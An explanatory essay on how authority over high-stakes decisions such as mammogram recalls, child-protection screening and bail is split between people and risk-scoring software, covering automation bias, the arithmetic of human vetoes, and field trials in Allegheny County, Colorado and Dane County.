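# Dividing high-stakes decisions between people and machines: the last word, partnership and groupthink

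## What is divided when a person and a machine decide together?

Computer programs now estimate how likely a patient is to have cancer, a borrower to default or a defendant to skip trial, and a person usually remains responsible for what happens next. Somebody has to decide how much the estimate counts and whose judgement stands when the person and the machine disagree. A last-word rule settles the second question, and the one most people favour is that a human should always make the final decision. But a last-word rule covers only one part of the work that goes into a decision, and that part does not always determine the outcome.

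A radiologist screening women for breast cancer reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Software trained on earlier mammograms gives each new one a risk score, an estimate of how likely cancer is. A judge who sees a defendant shortly after arrest decides whether the man waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge also has a risk score, which estimates the chance that the defendant will miss his court date or commit another offence. A program computes it from facts such as his age, pending charges and previously missed hearings. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) lists bail and breast-cancer diagnosis among the uses of decision software that researchers have studied.

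These decisions are high-stakes partly because the harm can be severe. A missed tumour can kill, and a defendant can lose his job after a few weeks in jail. The harm also can't be undone. No court can give back weeks spent in a cell, whereas a bank that wrongly refuses a loan can grant it next month. The people affected also have rights, however accurate the decisions are. The defendant has a right to a hearing and to reasons, and the patient has a right to know what she is consenting to. Caution doesn't settle much, because both kinds of error hurt someone. A needless recall means weeks of fear and perhaps a biopsy, and a defendant released by mistake can injure someone else.

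Meyer uses credit as an example of a decision with lower stakes. An algorithm can process thousands of applications an hour, while a person needs several minutes for each. He asks how much speed anyone should give up so that a human sees every one.

### The stages of a decision

Engineers long placed a whole system on a single scale of automation. The best-known scale, by Sheridan and Verplank, had ten levels, and each step up it meant more machine and less human control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale with four stages, each of which a designer can automate a lot, a little or not at all. In the two examples they look like this:

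| Stage | Mammogram | Pretrial release |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A radiographer takes the images; software fetches the woman's earlier ones | A court officer interviews the defendant; software pulls his record |
| Analysing it | Software scores the images; the radiologist reads them | Software computes the score; the judge weighs the charge and the lawyers' arguments |
| Choosing | Recall the woman or not | Release, release with conditions, or detain |
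| Acting | The clinic sends the letter and books the tests | The jail opens the door or keeps it shut |

A court could let software do nearly all the gathering and analysing of information but leave the choice to the judge. A clinic could have people take and read the images, then let a program decide from their notes who gets a letter. "Is it automated?" is a poor question about either place because the answer differs between stages of the decision.

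The rows also overlap. A score of 7% is only analysis until somebody sets a cut-off above which the software flags the scan. Whoever sets it makes part of the choice for every later patient, probably months in advance. Meyer argues more generally that people decide whether to build the tool, which data to feed it, which period the data should cover and what to do with the output. Much of what looks like the machine's share of a decision is therefore the work of people who never see the case.

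The person's share also changes when a machine takes over the stage before it. Parasuraman and his colleagues warned that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. A radiologist who sees the machine's score before she looks at the image is doing a different job from one who doesn't, even if her job description hasn't changed.

### Who signs, and whose judgement determines the result

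*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) distinguishes hard requirements for a human, such as a physician signing a diagnosis or a judge issuing a ruling, from soft ones, where the law allows a machine but the audience expects a person, as with a teacher in front of a class. In both cases a human has to take responsibility for the result, even if software did all the underlying work.

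Owning the result and determining it can come apart. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and the effective control over decisions real authority. They were writing about firms, and their model has a superior and a subordinate who looks into possible projects for her. She can always overrule him. With probability E she has informed herself, and then she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. Otherwise she knows nothing. If he has done his homework, which happens with probability e, she accepts his proposal, and on average that gives her a fraction α of B. Leaving out the cost of her own effort, she can expect

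E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

The two kinds of authority can differ widely. To take invented numbers, suppose she has formal authority over every case but informs herself in 20% of them, while he informs himself in 90%. Her judgement then determines 20% of the outcomes and his determines 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

In this model, a superior who knows nothing approves proposals without examining them (rubber-stamping) because a proposal from someone who knows something is better than a guess, not because she is lazy. How much she loses by doing so depends on α, which measures how well the subordinate's aims fit hers. Aghion and Tirole explain that real authority shifts to subordinates when one superior has too many decisions to make and too little time for each, conditions that would be familiar in a busy clinic or courthouse. Their example is the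 outside member of a thesis jury who gets involved only once the thesis has arrived, and by then can do little except accept it.

The model doesn't fit machines perfectly. Its subordinate admits when he has found nothing, but a scoring program will usually produce a number even for a defendant unlike anyone in its data, unless its makers have built in a way to abstain. Also, one of Aghion and Tirole's main reasons for giving the subordinate formal authority is that he then works harder, but software doesn't need that incentive.

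*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models an employer who can give a decision to either a worker or an AI system. When she needs the worker to put effort into learning about the case, she becomes more likely to leave him the decision, to spend less on the AI's reliability, and to adopt an AI that may be biased. This result comes from a model rather than from evidence about hospitals, but it supplies a reason for giving people the last word that doesn't depend on their being more accurate.

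Real authority can also shift without anyone deciding it should. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes how users see a system do well and start to defer to it, which creates an informal hierarchy based on real or perceived competence. It also matters who receives the machine's output. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) examines whether the output goes to the worker who does the task or to her supervisor, and whether the worker may act on it.

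According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), whoever controls which evidence and alternatives reach the decision-maker can shape a decision without any right to approve it. The paper treats human approval as meaningful only if the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and has real power to override. Otherwise, the approval is a formality, but the approver may still take the blame for the outcome. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes this position using researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

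### The possible arrangements

Organisations can combine formal authority and the four stages in many ways. Most of the practical argument concerns five:

- Under a human veto, a person may reject any machine output before it takes effect, and each rejection is an override.
- Under delegation, the machine decides some cases without a person judging each one, for instance by clearing the mammograms with the lowest scores.
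- Under machine overrule, the machine's output stands against the person's in certain cases, so that the clinic recalls a woman whom the radiologist had cleared.
- As conferring partners, person and machine exchange reasons before anyone settles the decision.
- With separate judgements, each side judges without seeing the other's answer, and a further step, such as a second radiologist, deals with the disagreements.

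The last two are partnership models, because both sides contribute before the decision is settled. They differ in how useful the human judgement is as a check, since a person who has already heard the machine's view may no longer judge independently. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, imagine a radiologist whose software questions her assumptions and suggests other readings of the image while she works. They say this way of working remains largely unrealised, and that in most current systems people validate, override or defer to the machine's recommendation.

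### How people go wrong with machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, over other available evidence. The Straits Times mentions drivers who followed their satellite navigation into rivers, and an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car run straight into an object on the road. In the clinic, a radiologist can pass over a shadow she would have stopped to examine on her own, because the software did not mark it.

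The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject machine advice that is better than one's own judgement. For example, a judge might see one low-scoring defendant abscond and ignore the scores from then on, even though they are more accurate than his own guesses. Meyer notes that people are not always averse to algorithms and that some studies find they prefer algorithmic judgement. Aversion is also easy to over-diagnose. Meyer cites a review of clinical decision support which found that practitioners used the software in only 34.2% of the events where they could have. This disuse would show aversion only if the advice was better than what the clinicians did without it, and for some of those systems it may well not have been.

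Appropriate reliance means following the machine when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A radiologist relies on software appropriately when she acts on its flag over a tumour she had missed and dismisses its flag over a harmless fold of skin. Counting overrides can't measure this, because two judges may each depart from the machine's score in one case out of ten, one correcting its mistakes and the other adding his own.

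Two more terms describe results. Augmentation means that person and machine together do better than the person alone. Synergy asks for more: together they must do better than the better of the two alone. Say that among 100 women with cancer a radiologist working alone finds 80, the software alone finds 88, and the two together find 85, with the same number of false alarms each time. That is augmentation, and a hospital could truthfully advertise it. It isn't synergy, because the software would have found three more by itself. Synergy would need at least 89. (Turchi and colleagues report that the first result is typical and the second rare.)

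### Fitts, Bainbridge and the leftover tasks

The question of who should do what is older than the software. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) were ten psychologists advising the American body that was planning future air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, included eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. They thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. A designer who followed the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave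 the rest to people.

The 1951 list assigns both running examples to people, because reading a mammogram is pattern perception and drawing a general rule from masses of past cases is induction. Software now does both. Fitts and his colleagues did acknowledge that nobody could foresee what machines might be built to do.

Later critics objected to more than the entries in the Fitts list. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) collect these objections, including that people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare, and that giving a task to a computer creates new human weaknesses instead of simply removing an old one. They still defend the list as a simple theory that captures the main regularity of automation, which is that designers automate what machines do better. Meyer treats "whoever does it best" as one of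 four rules for dividing work. The other three are based on what the law requires, on costs and benefits, and on the emotional and cognitive needs of the people involved. In a bail hearing, the law may well determine how the work is divided before anyone compares accuracy.

The 1951 report also concluded, less famously, that machines should as a rule monitor people, because people grow bored and inattentive when little happens. It called for equipment that would make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Under a human veto, the person monitors the machine instead.

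Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined what happens to the person left in charge of an automated process. She was a psychologist at University College London, and her cases came mostly from industrial plants, with some from cockpits. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate, which removes the easy parts of the job and makes the hard parts harder. Skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been watching may be an inexperienced one by the time something breaks and unusual skill is needed. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel, but a monitor who has to step in suddenly has no such time. Bainbridge also noted the irony that the best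 automated systems, which hardly ever need a human to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

Monitoring a machine is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An operator also cannot check in real time a computer that decides faster and considers more factors than he does, so he can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible and asked whose decision should be accepted, the operator's or the computer's, if management had installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

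Her paper is an argument based on scattered studies and plant experience rather than a test, and radiologists and judges are not plant operators. They can usually look again at the image or the file without a process getting out of control in the meantime, so they avoid the time pressure in her problem but not the rest of it. A hospital that buys software because it finds tumours that radiologists miss still has to explain on what grounds a radiologist should reject its answer.

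## When does a human veto improve on the machine's decisions?

When a radiologist rejects the software's answer to a yes/no question, she either corrects a mistake or makes one, because one of the two answers must be right. The cases she leaves alone come out as they would have without her. So the value of a human veto, counted in correct decisions, is the number of machine errors she corrects minus the number of correct answers she overturns.

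Suppose the machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer overrides it in 100. If 60 of those 100 were machine errors, she gains 60 correct decisions and loses 40, so the total rises to 920. If only 30 were errors, she gains 30 and loses 70, and the total falls to 860. The veto improves the total only if more than half of her overrides are right. Overrides picked at random would fall well short of that, because 100 of them would correct about 10 errors and reverse about 90 correct outputs, leaving 820 correct decisions.

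Disagreeing with the machine isn't a good enough reason to override it. Say a radiologist working alone is right 80% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 260 cases out of 1,000, and the software will be right in 180 of those. If she overrules it every time, the final accuracy is just her own 80%. (If the two tend to fail on the same cases, there is even less for her to correct.)

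### How many wrongful overrides a veto can afford

Write e for the share of outputs the machine gets wrong, c for the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and w for the share of correct outputs she wrongly overturns. The veto changes the accuracy by

c·e − w·(1 − e)

which is positive only if

w < c·e / (1 − e)

If a hospital's machine errs in 10% of cases and a reviewer catches half of those errors, her veto helps only when she wrongly overrides less than about 5.6% of the machine's correct outputs (0.05 ÷ 0.9). If the hospital switches to a machine that errs in only 1% of cases and she still catches half the errors, that limit drops to about 0.5%.

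| Machine errs in | Errors she corrects per 1,000 cases | Correct outputs she can overturn before the veto does harm | As a share of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 50 of 900 | 5.6% |
| 5% | 25 | 25 of 950 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 5 | 5 of 990 | 0.5% |

The condition is equivalent to c/w > (1 − e)/e. With the 10% machine, she has to be more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. With the 1% machine, she has to be more than 99 times as likely, which is hard when the images are ambiguous.

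A reviewer can catch more errors by being more suspicious, but then she also overturns more correct outputs. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a checker who faced no limit or penalty on false alarms could detect every error by rejecting everything. A hospital that reports only the errors its reviewers caught therefore leaves out the correct outputs they overturned. The paper models the checker's evidence as a noisy measurement that is higher, on average, when an error is present. In that model, suppose a reviewer catches half the errors and just breaks even, overturning one correct output for each error she catches. The average measurements with and without an error must then differ by about 1.6 standard deviations of the noise if the machine errs in 10% of cases, and by about 2.6 if it errs in 1%. Because precision grows with the square of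 that gap, she needs more than two and a half times as much evidence about each case at the lower error rate.

In principle, a reviewer who knew exactly how reliable she was would override the machine only when it was more likely wrong than right, so her veto could never lower the expected accuracy. She would hardly ever override a machine that is right 99% of the time.

The table also assumes that the reviewer catches half the errors of every machine, which is probably too high for better machines because their remaining errors may be harder to catch. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) tested this with software that compares two faces and declares a match when they are similar enough. Even untrained reviewers could catch some of its false matches. But at the strictest setting, where the software wrongly matches about one in 100,000 pairs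 of different people, their detection rate was less than half what it was at looser settings. Presumably the false matches that remain at a strict setting are of people who look alike. The detection rate also varied between algorithms with similar error rates, so a buyer can't tell from a product's accuracy how much a human check will add.

People may also stop trying to correct the machine. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, derived the conditions for synergy mathematically and found that it depends on either party's ability to identify and correct the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a strong advantage for the algorithm erodes the human corrections that synergy needs. But synergy could survive some automation bias as long as the human and machine errors were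 sufficiently unrelated.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far a needless recall and a missed cancer have counted the same. Suppose instead that a missed cancer counts as much as k needless recalls. If the radiologist recalls a woman whom the software had cleared, the override gains k if the software was wrong and loses 1 if it was right, so it is worth making when the chance that the software was wrong is above 1/(1 + k). Cancelling a recall gains 1 if the software was wrong and loses k if it was right, so the chance has to be above k/(1 + k). With k = 10, the threshold is about 9% for adding a recall and 91% for cancelling one.

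This can reverse the verdict on both of the reviewers in the first example. Suppose all 100 overrides by the one who brought accuracy down to 860 were extra recalls. She found 30 cancers at the price of 70 needless recalls, which is a net gain worth 230 needless recalls. Suppose the one who raised accuracy to 920 was only cancelling recalls. She spared 60 women a needless recall and missed 40 cancers, a net loss worth 340. (No screening programme would see that much cancer in 1,000 women, but the sum works the same way with realistic numbers.)

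Someone has to choose k, because the data can't determine it. That means deciding how many needless recalls are as bad as one missed cancer, or how many people a court may jail unnecessarily to prevent one offence. The measured value of the veto depends on this choice.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) offers an example, though its overseers were language models checking other work rather than people. When the overseers also received a detailed record of how the work had been done, the share of flawed items they missed fell from 1.4% to zero, but the share of good items they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. In a batch of 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer flawed items missed and 105 more good items rejected. Providing the record is then worthwhile only if missing a flawed item does at least fifteen times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

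### What the experiments found

Hospitals and courts rarely know c or w for their own staff, but experiments can measure the result more directly by comparing the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input, so the pooled results come close to testing the human veto.

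The results are in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. On average, person and machine together did better than the person alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). For tasks in which people chose among fixed options, which include every yes/no decision, the second figure was −0.27.

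The average hides a large split. Where the person was better alone, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). Where the machine was better alone, adding the person made things worse than leaving the machine to it (g = −0.54). One team's experiments, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, show both results with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI system that was right 73% of the time in each task:

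| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of the machine's 27 errors per 100 images. With the hotel reviews, they overturned more correct answers than wrong ones. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. They didn't test this, but it fits these figures, since someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the machine's answers to reject.

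The combination of person and software lost accuracy on the tasks that software does better than staff. Organisations tend to buy software for those tasks, so this result is a problem for anyone who hopes to make accurate software safe by adding a reviewer.

A human veto can make decisions much less accurate. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were truthful with the help of a model that was right about 90% of the time, but they were right only 76% of the time. They must have overturned at least about 14 of every 90 correct answers, and more if they corrected any of the model's errors. Telling participants the model's accuracy and confidence didn't prevent the loss. People are especially bad at detecting lies, so the same drop shouldn't be expected from radiologists. With a weak model, participants reached 57%, which wasn't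 significantly better than the model alone.

The 2024 figures are partly out of date. Most of the systems were not generative AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23, pooled on their own, show no overall loss or gain. The 2024 figures probably also overstate the loss slightly, because the baseline is the better of two noisy averages. Sometimes that average is better only by luck, which makes the baseline look stronger than it is.

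The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes an automated meta-analysis meant to update itself as new studies appear. Its October 2026 release contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

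That second figure rests on 54 experiments, whose results varied a lot. Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20 but stayed statistically significant. The difference between −0.35 and −0.23 does not show that human vetoes are getting worse, because the confidence intervals overlap and the two analyses cover different machines and tasks.

The researchers also looked for conditions associated with better results. AI helped people more when it was the stronger of the two, mostly in decision tasks. Experiments in which person and machine handled different parts of the task showed more augmentation and more synergy. Augmentation was also higher when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less than other participants. The researchers treat these findings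 as exploratory because the conditions overlap across studies and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. Some of the variation may also come from whether people learn how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of higher synergy where participants got this feedback.

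The 2026 analysis excludes simple predictive models, so it contains no evidence on human vetoes of the kind of risk score that a judge sees. It also leaves out unpublished work and anything not in English. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. That pattern was not statistically significant for synergy.

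The method is itself an example of delegation. AI agents searched for papers, screened 15,495 records, read the 2,403 that passed and extracted the numbers from the final 420. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check, and had a model from another company re-examine 30 papers at each stage. Its judgments matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. But even if a sample of 30 contains no errors, up to about one paper in ten could still have them, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors. The direction of the result is probably right, since it matches what the 2024 team found in a nearly separate set of studies, but its exact size is less certain.

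### When the reviewer knows something the machine doesn't

A reviewer has a weak case for overruling a more accurate machine if she looks at the same material. Her case is much stronger if she has private information, meaning something she knows that the machine had no access to. In the earlier example, the machine is right in 990 of 1,000 cases. If the reviewer learns a fact missing from its data by phone in five cases, and the machine is wrong in four of them, overriding all five raises the total to 993. She has caught 40% of the errors while overturning about 0.1% of the correct outputs. Her veto improves the results even if she is a worse judge than the machine in general, because she uses it only where she has private information.

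A person's extra information matters only if it improves the decision once the machine's output is known. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a framework and software for measuring this. Knowing more doesn't guarantee good overrides. Judges know plenty about a defendant that a risk score leaves out, yet their overrides have a mixed record.

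Some of the best evidence for the veto comes from child protection. In the United States, people who suspect abuse or neglect call a hotline, and screeners decide which families to investigate. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has given its screeners a risk score. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the score is calculated from administrative records and estimates the chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. The screener also knows what the caller just said, which is not in those records.

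Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had been feeding the tool wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the recorded values, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls or reports up to December 2017 and compared what workers did when the displayed score was right and when it was wrong.

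The workers paid attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have placed in the highest-risk group, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they didn't follow it blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15 out of 20, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigators' later findings suggest the workers were right to treat the two groups differently. The agency offered the family services in more than half of the investigated cases whose risk had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that band.

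They were less good at resisting scores that were too high. The tool labelled the riskiest cases "mandatory", although a worker could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval. Workers declined to investigate 43% of the cases that had this label by mistake, but also 34% of all cases with the label, which is far from the 9-to-1 ratio from earlier. The comparison is a bit unfair to them, because a correctly calculated high score doesn't justify investigating a call that contains no real allegation. Below the top band, workers showed no such clear tendency to discount displayed scores that were too high.

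De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could still hear the call and look up the correct records, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers were studying past decisions, so they couldn't vary these conditions. The faulty scores were also mostly close to the correct ones. The study shows that trained people in a real job can sometimes notice when a score doesn't fit the case. It is weaker evidence on whether they can improve on a score whose inputs are correct.

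Faults like this one are a reason to keep a veto that looks wasteful in normal times. A reviewer might catch half of all errors and wrongly overturn 2% of correct outputs. If the machine errs in 1% of cases, her veto adds a net total of about 15 errors per 1,000 decisions. If a fault pushes the error rate to 30%, her veto prevents a net total of about 136. It therefore prevents as many errors as it adds if the machine has such a fault roughly one month in ten. A hospital or agency that could detect faults faster by other means would need her less.

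*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a later field experiment that measured what happened to the children. It took place in a Colorado county where teams of about six social workers discuss each report and decide together whether to investigate. For 17 months, chance determined whether a team could see a family's risk score. The trial covered 4,681 children. The score used past records to predict whether a child would be removed from home, and its designers deliberately left out the current allegation. The workers knew this and had trained on examples of what it meant. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse gets a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history gets a high score even if the new call describes nothing that legally counts as abuse.

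Hospital visits for injuries fell by 29% among children whose teams could see the score, from 0.21 per child to about 0.15. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 6% to 51% based on the standard error. Teams that saw the score chose differently among children with similar scores, but they didn't investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Their notes mention siblings, custody and recent changes more often, and the benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills infer that the score saved teams effort in piecing together a family's history and drew their attention to what was new in the call.

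That is strong evidence that the score helped the workers. Whether the workers improved on the score is harder to establish, because the score alone never decided a family's case. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated only the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the machine's favour, that children outside that 30% whom workers had investigated would have been no worse off without a visit. For plausible estimates of how much an investigation helps, workers with the score still did better than the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract of the August 2025 revision makes a stronger claim, that people with the tool "outperformed the algorithm on its own". The January version supports only the weaker claim that they did at least about as well.

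Their most direct evidence on overrides concerns the children with the top score of 20 whom teams decided not to investigate. When teams couldn't see the score, these children later suffered more harm than average, by almost 0.6 standard deviations on an index of hospital visits. When teams could see it, they left just as many high-scoring children uninvestigated, but those children did only slightly worse than average. The teams had become better at choosing which high scores to override. A rule requiring them to investigate every child who scored 20 would have raised the number of investigations by a fifth and, by the researchers' estimate, brought little further benefit.

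In Northampton County, the benefit seems to have come from following the score more closely. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo report their randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals, in which supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. So a score can help both workers who follow it and workers who look beyond it, but neither trial shows what the score would have achieved if nobody could reject it. The Colorado researchers couldn't include a group of cases decided by the score alone, because the law there requires investigations of some low-scoring children and rules out investigations of some high-scoring ones.

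## What have judges done with the last word over risk scores?

Bail hearings are a good place to test a human veto. In many American courts, the judge sees a risk score but can ignore it, and researchers can see within months whether a released defendant turned up for trial. They have compared judges with scores in several of these courts and got conflicting results.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known risk scores, gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new crime. It also includes a yes/no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. The inputs are the defendant's age and criminal history, chiefly earlier convictions and missed court dates. They don't include race or gender. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, reports that the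 designers appear to have estimated the weights from past cases with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

A second formula combines the three results with local considerations, such as the county's resources and how much misbehaviour it will tolerate, to produce a recommendation. The recommendation therefore contains a policy choice as well as a prediction. The judge gets a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them, and may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

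None of these tools predicts very well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, whose AUC values ran from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who went on to misbehave than to one who didn't, so a coin toss would get 0.5. A judge therefore has much more room to correct a bail score than a reviewer has to correct a machine that is right 99% of the time.

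### The defendants nobody can check

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether he would have come back if released, so a mistaken detention goes undetected. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge whose decisions they want to evaluate also determines which cases have an observed outcome.

Researchers can go wrong when they guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Suppose two men have the same low risk score, and the judge releases one but jails the other because a police report mentions a packed suitcase, a sign that he might flee. A researcher who sees only the scores would assume the second man would have behaved like the first, and would count his detention as an error.

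Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined what share of the bail judges in one large city did worse than the city's algorithm. No one can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so the answer ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether they assumed that all of these defendants would have behaved well or that all would have misbehaved.

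Researchers can narrow this range by randomising which cases come with a score, or by studying courts that assign cases to strict and lenient judges more or less at random. The conflicting results come from these two methods.

### The trial in Dane County

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe is the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working criminal court. The trial enrolled cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases as they came in, and the judge received the PSA printout only if the number was even. Only the clerk knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group.

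In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Sometimes the defence lawyer also described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area, or the prosecutor commented on the arrest or the defendant's record. The judge could then accept a signature bond, a written promise to return, or demand cash bail, which the defendant has to deposit before he can go home.

The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests. The 2024 draft by Ben-Michael and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, counts how often the judge and the PSA agreed:

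| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in about 70% of cases when the judge didn't see the PSA and 75.5% when the judge did. But the judge granted 705 signature bonds in each group, so seeing the PSA seems to have changed which defendants were given cash bail without changing the number who were.

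Whether those changes were improvements depends partly on outcomes nobody saw. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) counts two kinds of error. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, or require cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The records show only the first kind.

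Randomisation gets round the second difficulty. It put a similar mix of people in both groups, so the share who would have behaved well on a signature bond should be the same in each. Each of those people either got a signature bond and was recorded as a success, or had to post cash needlessly. If the share of successes is one percentage point higher in one group, the share of needless cash bail must be one point lower. The researchers still don't know how many errors the judge made in total, but they can estimate how much the score changed that number.

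In the counts that Imai and colleagues first published, 494 of 943 defendants (52.4%) without the PSA got a signature bond and were not caught in a new crime. With the PSA, 503 of 948 did (53.1%), so needless cash bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. On slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant effect on either kind of error or on total errors. They call their estimates relatively precise, but a rough calculation from the first counts gives a margin of about 7 points either way on total errors, so the study could have missed an improvement of a few points.

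The averages may also hide opposite effects. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky, but had little effect on racial differences.

### Could the score have decided alone?

The PSA never set bail on its own in Dane County, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate what it would have recommended in every case. Where its recommendation matched a judge's decision to require only a signature bond, they knew the outcome. For the other cases they worked out the best and worst possible results, which gives a range instead of a single number.

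Even with that uncertainty, the PSA alone would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail than the judge did, without clearly reducing the number of mistaken signature bonds. The paper's abstract concludes that replacing the judge with the score gives worse classification. For new crimes in the whole sample, that conclusion depends on how much each error matters. The judge did clearly better only if one needless cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as one new crime after a signature bond. Below that, the comparison was ambiguous, and the PSA did not do clearly better at any weighting tested, from 1:100 to 100:1. The 2024 draft has a firmer result for missed court dates and violent crimes, where the PSA's total error rate was significantly higher.

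Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which the judge should see or follow the PSA, and found them only among defendants with fairly high scores on both scales and the violence flag. Showing the PSA only in those cases would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

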